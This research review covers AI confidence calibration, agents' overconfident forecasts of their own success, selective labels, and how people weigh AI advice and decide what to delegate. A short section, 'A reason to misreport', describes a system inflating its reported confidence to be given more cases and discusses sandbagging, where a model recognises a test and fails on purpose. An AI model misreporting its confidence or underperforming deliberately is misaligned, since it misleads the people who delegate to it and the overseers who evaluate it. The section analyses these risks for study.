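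In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a classifier called Jev had a calibration error of 2 points overall and 7.7 in its worst category of request. Some of that gap may be noise, because a category could have as few as 30 requests. Discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, also varies between groups. For *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), Cacioli collected answers and stated confidence from 33 language models on up to 1,500 exam questions each. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.71 overall, but 0.89 on applied and professional subjects and 0.49 on natural science. Its confidence was therefore useless for choosing which science questions to delegate, which a reader could not tell from the overall figure.

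### How well current models do

Overall AUROC in Cacioli's study ranged from 0.50, for a very small model, to 0.81, for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus improved between versions 4.1 and 4.5 by becoming less confident in the mistakes it still made. Google's Gemma models improved mainly by making fewer confident mistakes. The newer Gemma model was about as confident as the older one in the mistakes that remained, so a confidence threshold will not catch them.

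A more accurate model's confidence does not always separate correct answers from incorrect ones better. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a small medical test in which GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate than the smaller GPT-4.1 nano but had a lower AUROC for this separation, 0.79 against 0.87.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable without inside knowledge. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875, and lower is better. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, but five did worse than the guesser.

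Models are still overconfident on very hard questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* ranks models on 2,500 expert-written questions. At launch, the models had calibration errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%. The current leader gets 55% right with a calibration error of 39 points, and the runner-up gets 47% right with a calibration error of 20 points.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models on 41 financial questions, three times each. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol always stated at least 90% confidence but was right 83% of the time. Claude Fable 5 also stated at least 90% confidence on most answers, and 95% of those were right. After Sánchez added irrelevant documents, 89% of Claude Fable 5's answers at that confidence level were right, though its average stated confidence on them barely changed.

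### Agents' forecasts of their own success

Someone delegating a long task would want to know beforehand how likely it is to succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one agent attempt each of 100 difficult programming tasks. Other agents built on the same model estimated its chance of success, either before it started or after reading the finished code.

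| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after reading the code | AUROC before the work | AUROC after reading the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Reading the finished code did not help the agents tell success from failure and may have made them worse at it, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Telling reviewers to look for bugs made them less overconfident. But for GPT-5.2 Codex, this instruction lowered the forecasts for good and bad code equally, so recalibrating the forecasts on past results would have helped more.

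Overconfidence matters most when the agent decides whether to take a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could complete about half of them. The models' choices were sensible given their forecasts of success, but those forecasts were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. Failures led Claude Sonnet 3.5 to decline more contracts, while GPT-4.1's choices hardly changed.

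Forecasts made while an agent is working are not much better. In the study by Li and colleagues, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60 at the halfway point. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their confidence halfway through had little to do with the answer they eventually gave. The researchers got better results by letting an agent finish and then retrying if its final confidence was low.

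*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that combining confidence in each step does not reliably predict whether an agent will complete a task either. An agent that is 95% reliable on each of ten necessary steps has about a 60% chance of completing them all if its errors are independent, but a 95% chance if they always occur together.

Passing an agent's own tests can be weak evidence that its code is correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), 52.7% of the pieces of code that passed the agent's final test also passed a hidden test, compared with 50.4% of all pieces. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that 59% of failures by ten coding models came after a clean test run.

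### Changed conditions and rare cases

An estimate of reliability based on past cases can fail when new cases differ from them, a problem called distribution shift. Alves and Vermeersch tested their internal-state predictor on six new sets of questions. With the old threshold, the accuracy of the automated answers fell from 95% to 88%. Even with a threshold chosen in hindsight, the predictor could automate only 21% of the new answers at 95% accuracy, down from 62%.

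The usual remedy is to have people check a random sample of high-confidence cases and to recalibrate when accuracy falls. Utah's plan to review 5–10% of renewals could serve this purpose. But checks detect a change only after some errors have happened, and a small sample may miss a modest decline for months.

Reliability is hard to predict for rare cases, even when nothing changes. If the software has been right on all 30 past requests for an uncommon drug, its true error rate could still be almost 10%. You would need about 300 requests without an error to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%. Discrimination is also hard to measure in accurate systems, because there are few errors to study. One of Cacioli's more striking results, for the model GLM-5, rested on three wrong answers.

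Pooling the uncommon drug with similar ones provides more data, but this helps only if the software is about as reliable on all of them. The clinic can instead send every request for the uncommon drug to a physician, though the physician may also have seen few such requests.

### The selective labels problem

When a loan officer rejects an applicant, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. D'Amour encountered it while helping a small-loans company evaluate an AI system (*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, 2025). He could check the system's rejections of applicants the officers had approved, because those loans had been made, but not its approvals of applicants the officers had rejected.

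Suppose the AI would approve 700 applicants. Officers approved 550 of them, of whom 30 defaulted, and rejected the other 150. Because no one knows how many of those 150 would have defaulted, the AI's default rate could be anywhere from 4% (30 of 700) to 26% (180 of 700). Training only on approved cases can make the problem worse. In a constructed example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the data from the cases the model accepts contain only successes, so retraining pushes the model to the most extreme setting allowed.

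Reweighting the approved applicants to resemble the rejected ones cannot help with kinds of applicant whom officers never approve. It also fails if officers acted on something they did not record, such as an applicant's manner. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that in such cases the data may give only a range of possible values, unless one makes strong assumptions.

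D'Amour describes a method by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues that narrows the range with a randomised trial. Some cases go to officers with AI advice and others to officers without it. The two groups approve different people, so together they reveal more outcomes. Outcomes are still unknown for applicants whom the AI would approve but officers in both groups would reject.

Another approach uses expert opinion in place of missing outcomes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose learning from decisions on which experts consistently agree. Where treatment decisions left it unknown whether patients would have recovered, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses. If the experts share a mistaken belief, both methods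 will build it into the estimate.

### Wrong labels

Recalibration treats the recorded outcome as the truth. Health records, for example, may use the cost of a patient's care as a measure of how much care the patient needed, as *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* notes. Patients who needed care but could not get it would then look healthy, and a system that underestimated their needs would look well calibrated. Similarly, a physician's approval of a renewal shows agreement with the software but doesn't establish that the renewal was safe.

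Labelling and grading errors can also make a system look worse than it is. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that around 30% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong. A model that confidently gives the true answer to such a question is scored as overconfident. Sánchez found that his automatic grader had rejected correct answers because a date or a sum of money was in an unexpected format. Under the original grading, six models had stated at least 80% confidence on 72% of their wrong answers. Provisional corrections reduced that share to about 50%.

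Experts can recheck a sample of labels, but this is slow and works only if they do not repeat the original error. Records alone cannot show whether the labels are correct. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that an apparent difference between groups of patients may be real or may come from biased diagnosis.

### A reason to misreport

A system may also report a confidence that does not reflect its chance of being right. For instance, if its developer trained it to be given as many cases as possible, it would be rewarded for reporting 99% every time. One remedy is to penalise inaccurate reports. Under the Brier score, a system with a 70% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.30 if it reports 100%. But this encourages accurate reports only if the added penalty for exaggerating outweighs the reward.

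An organisation can also ignore what the system reports about itself and estimate reliability from past outcomes or the system's internal state. This assumes that the system behaves the same way in use as it did on the cases used for the estimate. A system that could recognise a test might behave differently during it or fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barkan and colleagues argue that the models they tested would be bad at sandbagging, because a model must know which questions it can answer to hit a chosen low score, and an overconfident one would score noticeably below its target. Better self-knowledge would make models' forecasts of their own success more useful to people deciding what to delegate, but it would also make sandbagging harder to detect.

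## How do people weigh an AI prediction against their own judgement?

An accurate prediction helps people only if they give it the right weight. When people use an AI's prediction as advice, they have to combine it with their own judgement, and when they decide whether to delegate, they have to compare the AI's chance of being right with their own. People make mistakes at both, and trusting AI too much or too little doesn't fully explain these mistakes.

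### A model of the weights

Suppose a radiologist estimates from an X-ray that a patient has a 30% chance of pneumonia, and an AI system then puts the chance at 90%. She should multiply the two odds if half of such patients have pneumonia, both probabilities are calibrated, and she and the AI rely on separate evidence. Her odds are 3 to 7 and the AI's are 9 to 1, so the combined odds are 27 to 7, or a 79% chance of pneumonia.

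Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so economists write the final judgement as a weighted sum:

log odds of final judgement = b × log odds of AI's prediction + c × log odds of own judgement

The log odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. An ideal reasoner in this situation has b = c = 1. Someone with b below 1 treats the AI's evidence as weaker than it is, and someone with c above 1 treats their own as stronger than it is.

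*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) estimated these weights for professional radiologists. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) estimated them for members of the public who checked facts online. The table applies both sets of weights to the example.

| | b | c | The AI's 90% counts as | Own 30% counts as | Final judgement |
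|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | 1 | 1 | 90% | 30% | 79% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.88 | 64% | 32% | 46% |
| Lay fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 85% | 20% | 60% |

The radiologists and the fact-checkers both stayed too close to their own first view, but for different reasons. The radiologists gave their own evidence nearly the right weight but heavily discounted the AI's. The fact-checkers discounted the AI's evidence only a little but gave too much weight to their own. Correcting this overconfidence would have recovered most of the accuracy the fact-checkers lost through poor weighting, while correcting their neglect of the AI's evidence would have recovered almost none.

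The fact-checking researchers suggest that professionals tend to know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to such advice. This is only a hypothesis, because the two experiments also used different tasks and AI systems.

### The radiology experiment

For the radiology experiment, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers. The radiologists examined chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. They saw each X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

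The AI was CheXpert, an academic system from 2019 trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. Its only input was the image. The radiologists first read about its accuracy and studied its output on 50 example patients. Then, for each case, they used a slider to give the probability of each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

The researchers used three versions of the experiment. In the largest, 159 radiologists never saw the same patient twice. In another, 33 radiologists in Vietnam read 60 patients' X-rays in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In the third, the remaining 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. The last two versions show how the same person's judgement of the same patient changes when the AI's prediction is available.

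Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. Accuracy here means agreement with those specialists, who could all be wrong about a patient. The main results held under several other definitions of the right answer.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions shrank the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they could use information that the AI lacked.

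The average includes both gains and losses. The AI's predictions helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it gave a mid-range probability. They helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. About half of the radiologists (48%) did better with the AI than without it.

Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the harm, because a radiologist who adjusts her judgement in the right direction, but not far enough, still improves it. Something else must have moved radiologists' judgements in the wrong direction, or too far.

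### Counting the same evidence twice

The AI's prediction was based on the same image the radiologists saw. If a shadow on a lung influences both the prediction and the radiologist's own judgement, the prediction partly repeats what the radiologist already knows. Treating it as independent evidence is called correlation neglect.

Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition, and a radiologist and an AI each put one patient's chance at 30% because of the same shadow. The AI's prediction adds no new evidence, so the right answer is still 30%. But the prediction is three times the usual rate, so it looks like further evidence of disease. Taken alone, it raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of about 3.9. If the radiologist multiplies her own odds by that factor, she gets a probability of 62%.

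If she used the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, which they apply to the change from the usual rate, she would arrive at about 40%. She avoids most of the error because she distrusts the AI, but she would still have done better without the prediction. The real radiologists made this kind of mistake. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their own probabilities on average, whereas an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

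The researchers also divided the readings into three groups by the expected effect of ignoring the overlap. In the table, error is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Expected effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement moves the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
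| Judgement moves the right way, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Judgement moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The gains in the first group almost exactly cancel the losses in the other two, which is why there is no average benefit. An ideal reasoner would have reduced her error in all three groups.

These mistakes change how cases should be divided between radiologists and the AI. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area on the lung, Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division using the AI's prediction and a cost of $10 for a radiologist's time. If missing a case costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost everything alone. If a miss costs enough, radiologists should take about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction, although a radiologist who reasoned ideally should see it in every case she handled.

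This is a striking argument against decisions made with AI advice, but it comes from a study of one image classifier, used by radiologists who had little practice with it. The study also treats each condition separately. The researchers leave open whether training would correct the mistakes and whether the result applies to generative AI.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out when AI advice harms people who ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own, an error called correlation neglect. If the overlap is small, the advice still helps them. If it is moderate, advice from a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a sufficiently strong AI helps. If it is large, advice is never the best arrangement, and the organisation should let people decide alone until the AI is good enough to decide alone.

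In the model, automation eventually becomes the best option in all three cases if AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it. The model assumes that people ignore the overlap completely but otherwise give the AI full weight. Real radiologists gave it much less weight, which limits both the harm and the benefit.

One of the researchers behind the experiments suggested in an interview with MIT IDE, a centre for research on the digital economy, that developers could address this problem by training an AI system to focus on information that people are not already using. Like the delegates that Greenwood and colleagues designed, such a system might score worse on its own but be more useful to the person working with it.

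### Knowing one's own limits

People who delegate a decision before seeing the AI's answer can't double-count that answer, but they need to know how likely they are to be right themselves. In 2022, Andreas Fügener and colleagues tested delegation between people and an AI system that classified images. Joint performance improved when the AI chose which images to pass to people, but not when people chose which to pass to the AI.

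The participants often did not know which images they would get wrong. Reluctance to use the AI was not the problem, since they seemed to value its help and sensibly delegated the images they found difficult. But someone who feels sure of a wrong answer sees no reason to delegate the decision, so this kind of mistake is hard to correct by persuading people to trust AI more.

The lay fact-checkers had the same problem. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. People who know their limits seem to benefit more from advice. In the radiology experiment, neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would gain from it. But a 2026 reanalysis by Daniel Martin, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more.

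Gor and colleagues ran a quiz tournament in which an AI teammate could answer some questions for the team without asking. A wrong answer could lose the team points and shut it out of the question. Before any question, the players could withdraw this authority by muting the AI for the rest of the game.

Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them on. They captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight, even though only 9% of the decisions to mute came at the best moment. Another 73% came too late, when the AI might already have lost the team points, and 18% came too early, by an average of about ten questions in a 20-question game. The one team that lost points by muting was a strong team that muted its AI too readily.

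On other questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. Their share of right answers rose from 43% to 82%. According to the final published figures, they missed 3.7% of their opportunities to adopt a correct suggestion, and the AI misled them in 1.5% of the cases where it could have.

Agreement caused more trouble. When one AI teammate repeated the players' own wrong answer, the players failed to adopt the correct suggestion 60.7% of the time. An AI that makes the same mistake as a person can make that mistake harder to correct. When people and AI disagreed, choosing by the AI teammates' stated confidence was barely better than chance.

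Skill at the quiz did not predict skill at using AI. One strong team followed its AI teammates too little, while a weak team followed them too much. An organisation's best performer may therefore not be the best person to decide what to delegate to AI.

### How people learn what an AI can do

People also have to update their estimate of an AI's accuracy as they gain experience with it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers fixed the system's accuracy on each task in advance. Participants estimated its accuracy, saw results, and chose whether to accept its output or act on their own.

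Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. If the evidence justified raising an estimate from 60% to 80%, a typical participant would have reached about 70%. Beliefs also partly carried over between tasks. A participant who finished one task with a ten-point higher opinion of the AI began the next with an opinion three to four points higher.

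Some carry-over may be reasonable, because a system that is good at one task is often good at others. But because people learn slowly, a bad impression from travel planning can discourage them from using a good grammar checker for some time. Erlei and colleagues saw the same kind of carry-over in what people delegated in their crop-watering experiment.

Whether participants relied on the AI depended mainly on how accurate they believed it was. The evidence on self-confidence is less clear. Biswas and colleagues report in their abstract that confidence reduced reliance even among people with the same opinion of the AI, but they report in their introduction that it had no such effect.

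People's beliefs about an AI's ability can make their use of it diverge over time. In a study that followed 875 store managers, those who recognised the AI's capability gradually delegated more to it, while others reduced its role. Managers' views of the AI's performance affected how willing they were to delegate, and that willingness affected their later views of what it could do. A manager who stops delegating may see fewer of the successes that would change their mind. Managers who were more willing to delegate tended to perform better, but this may be because good managers notice sooner when a tool works.

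Feedback can speed up learning. The quiz players usually found out within minutes whether an answer was right. When their AI teammates disagreed, the players picked the correct suggestion 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end. Physicians renewing prescriptions may not learn of an error for months, if ever.

People also differ in how much they want to make decisions themselves. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked 810 volunteers to separate facts about food from myths, with optional help from ChatGPT. People who generally prefer to leave decisions to others asked for its verdict more often, spent less time reading its explanations and reported relying on it more. They may delegate for reasons that have little to do with the AI's accuracy.

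### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known lines of research seem to conflict on whether people are biased against algorithms. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, often their own, and offered a bonus for accuracy. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so make mistakes, were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

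In a 2019 study, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore gave people identical advice on numerical estimates and forecasts but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, an effect the researchers called algorithm appreciation.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the participants had seen and what they were comparing. Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail, while in Dietvorst's experiments watching it perform put people off. Logg and her colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate rather than another person's. Professional forecasters also gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

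Erlei and colleagues note that people have sometimes preferred algorithms for tasks they see as objective, and that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its output. In their own experiment, they found moderate evidence that people delegated the hard crop somewhat more readily to an AI with frequent small errors than to one with rare large ones. People may therefore be especially averse to AI in medicine, where errors can be rare and serious.

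People can show appreciation in Logg's sense and still give algorithms too little weight. Someone with b = 0.5 for an algorithm and b = 0.3 for an equally accurate stranger prefers the algorithm but neglects half of its evidence. For delegation, the weight should match the AI's accuracy, and a comparison with human advice cannot show whether it does.

### Trying less with a better AI

People may put less effort into their own judgement when they have a good AI. In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's 2022 experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, professional recruiters assessed job applicants with help from AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with the weaker one. Agarwal and colleagues put the fall in effort at nearly 40%.

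It can be reasonable for people to put less effort into checking a more accurate AI. Suppose a recruiter uses an AI to assess 100 applicants. A weak AI gets 75 right and a better one 85, so she can find up to 25 errors with the first but only 15 with the second, and an hour of checking corrects fewer errors. If she corrects 16 of the weak AI's errors, 91 assessments end up correct. If she stops checking the better AI, only 85 are correct. Stopping may be reasonable given what her time is worth to her, and still be a bad result for her employer.

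Better AI does not always have this effect. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. But this did little to worsen their own judgement, and making the AI's predictions vaguer would not have made people more accurate. The radiologists took about 4% longer when they could see the AI's predictions.

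The difference may depend on how much a person's own work can add and on whether they expect to find errors. None of the radiologists read more than 240 cases for the experiment, and the fact-checkers each spent less than about an hour on theirs. Someone who has used a reliable system for years and can't remember its last mistake has far more reason to stop checking for errors.

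## What should people be shown before they decide whether to delegate?

A delegation assessment is a structured presentation of evidence that should help people compare the AI's chance of being right with their own. It might give the AI's overall accuracy, its confidence on each case, its record on different types of case, or explanations of its answers. It might also let people practise and see how they did.

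More information does not always help. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments. Explanations and other interventions made people's reliance on the AI more appropriate in seven, made it less appropriate in five, and showed no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices. Several of the best-known experiments are five or six years old and used simple classifiers or simulated AI systems, so they are better evidence about how people read a display than about what current AI can do.

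### Overall accuracy

Telling people that an AI is highly accurate makes them follow it more often, whether it is right or wrong. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) cites an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan on spotting deceptive reviews. The AI was right 87% of the time, and people working without it were right 51% of the time. Participants who were shown the AI's accuracy accepted more of its answers, both right and wrong, and did better because most of the answers were right.

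That kind of gain depends on the AI being accurate. Suppose a display leads people to accept an extra 10% of an AI's answers to yes-or-no questions, whether or not the answers are right, without teaching them when to trust the AI. If the AI is right on 870 of 1,000 questions, people gain 87 right answers and lose 13. If it is right on 500, they gain 50 and lose 50.

Overall accuracy is more useful for choosing between AI systems. In the quiz tournament that Gor and colleagues ran, teams drafted AI teammates known only by nicknames. The teams had no accuracy figures but could watch the systems play, and their draft order roughly matched the systems' actual scores (correlation 0.76 in person and 0.57 online). The differences were probably easy to notice because the systems' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. People choosing between closely matched systems would need accuracy figures.

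### Confidence on each case

Zhang and colleagues asked 72 people to predict whether Americans in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts such as age, education and occupation. After 20 practice cases, each participant predicted 40 more and chose each time between their own prediction and the AI's. Half saw the AI's prediction before choosing, and the other half chose without seeing it. Within each half, some participants also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

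Participants who saw this confidence figure chose the AI's prediction more often when the figure was above 80%. Those who did not see it relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level. The pattern was the same whether or not participants could see the prediction, so the figure can guide people who delegate without seeing what the AI predicted.

Yet the final predictions were no more accurate. The AI was right on 75% of the cases and the participants on 65%. Cases where the AI had low confidence were hard for people too. Participants did worse than the AI at every level of its confidence, so using their own judgment in the low-confidence cases did not help.

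Confidence scores from different systems may not be comparable. When a quiz question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one AI teammate answered carbon with 93% confidence, while another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Such mismatches may explain why choosing by confidence barely beat chance in the tournament. Anyone assessing several systems should therefore first recalibrate their scores on the same past cases.

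### Records by type of case

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what people need to know about the AI and the task. Their 240 participants also predicted incomes, this time from four facts. For each of 12 cases, participants rated how well suited they and the AI were to the case and then, without seeing the AI's answer, decided whether to delegate it.

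One group could look up how income varied with each fact, such as the share of people in an occupation who earned more than $50,000. Another could look up how the AI's accuracy varied with each fact. A third group could look up both, and a control group could look up neither.

| Information available | Joint accuracy compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| How income varies | +1.7 points (not significant) |
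| AI's accuracy by type of case | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Both | +7.2 points |

Participants who saw only the AI's accuracy did much worse than those who also saw how incomes vary, even though they delegated slightly more cases and the AI was more accurate than the participants. Knowing that the AI predicts engineers' incomes well is of limited use to someone who doesn't know how hard those incomes are to predict. Seeing how incomes vary may also have improved the participants' own predictions on the cases they kept.

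*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) reports a similar benefit when people make decisions with AI advice. Information about the task environment helped them notice when the AI was wrong, although using that information took more effort.

An assessment can also show people their own results. Zhang and colleagues showed every participant their own accuracy and the AI's on the last ten practice cases, so the experiment had no comparison group to test whether these figures helped. The argument for including them rests indirectly on Fügener's finding that people often do not know which cases they will get wrong.

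The assessment should also compare partial delegation with letting the AI decide everything. *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* describes three image-classification experiments in which people improved by delegating to an AI but did not outperform the AI working alone.

### Explanations

Explanations are supposed to help people notice faulty reasoning. In early studies, people did better with an AI's explained answer than alone, which seemed to confirm this, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone would have done better still. They ran experiments with AI systems that were about as accurate as the participants. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an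 explanation, such as highlighted phrases that supported the answer.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time when people saw only the AI's confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted phrases. Explanations did not significantly improve joint accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the admission test, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

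This happens because such an explanation presents the evidence for one answer, and there is often some evidence for a wrong one. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, an AI that wrongly classes it as positive will highlight the praise, and the reader may stop there. For the admission test, the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every wrong option. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, add that people may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, without checking what the explanation says.

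Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases. But doubting the AI doesn't help people who can't work out the right answer themselves, and overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

Explanations are more useful when checking them is easier than answering the question. On the book reviews, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could recognise its mistakes. In the quiz tournament, explanations that cited specific clues helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. On one question, one AI teammate gave the same answer as the players with 95% confidence, and another gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players switched to the second teammate's answer, which was correct, because its explanation cited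 the text of the question.

The tournament is more recent than the other experiments, though its AI agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best. It also shows only a correlation, since systems that cite evidence well may be better in other ways. Players were sometimes drawn to quotations and familiar wording when sound reasoning was a better sign of a right answer.

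### Committing before seeing the answer

Buçinca and colleagues tested several forms of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they follow an AI. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Depending on the forcing design, participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer, or click a button to see it.

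| | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| AI's suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs made people less likely to follow the AI into a mistake, but when the AI was wrong, they still did worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people using these designs also got fewer answers right when the AI was right. The three designs did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence here that committing to an answer first works better than waiting. Participants found these designs more complex, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from them.

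Someone who delegates a case never sees the AI's answer, so they can't compare it with a decision they made beforehand. An assessment can include past cases to make this comparison possible. The person decides each case, says whether they would have delegated it, and only then sees the AI's answer and the outcome.

### Practice with feedback

Most experiments give people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies of people working with AI. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right.

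The researchers compared how well people and AI performed together with how well the better of the two performed alone. When people had explanations but no feedback, the pair did 0.31 standard deviations worse. With both explanations and feedback, the pair did 0.30 standard deviations better, though the plausible range ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback may help because people who learn the outcomes can work out which explanations to believe.

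But only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so the difference may have other causes. In the review-reading experiments, participants learned after every case whether they were right and still gained nothing overall from explanations.

Practice also has to include some of the AI's mistakes. If an AI is right 95% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 20 randomly chosen cases will contain no errors. Practice can include extra errors, but people should then be told the true error rate, or they will think the AI is worse than it is.

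### Notice that the AI has deferred

There is little evidence on whether people should be told when an AI passes a case to them. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, cites work by Patrick Hemmer and colleagues in which people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI passed cases to them, whether or not they knew it was doing so.

There is still a statistical reason to tell them, because deferred cases differ from ordinary ones. Suppose 3% of all prescription renewal requests are unsafe, but 15% of deferred ones are. A physician talks to a patient and learns something five times as common among unsafe requests as among safe ones. She should put the risk at 13% if she thinks the request is ordinary, but at 47% if she knows that the AI deferred it.

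This assumes that what she learned is separate from whatever made the AI defer. If both come from the same fact, she would count it twice. The notice should therefore state that the AI deferred and give the reason, such as a missing laboratory result.

### What a reliability figure leaves out

People may not want to delegate a task to an AI even if it does the task well. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) groups the considerations behind this decision into four factors.

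| Factor | Components | Example of what a reliability figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Enjoyment, wish to master the task, value of the task | Whether the person wants to do it themselves |
| Difficulty | Social skills, creativity, effort, expertise, human ability | How much work the AI would save |
| Risk | Accountability, uncertainty, impact | Who answers for a mistake and how much harm it does |
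| Trust | AI's ability, need for explanations, alignment with the person's values | Whether the AI would protect the person's interests |

The researchers collected about 1,000 responses covering 100 tasks. Each respondent rated one task and chose whether people should do it alone, lead with AI help, help while the AI leads, or leave it all to the AI. The average preference was not full automation for any task.

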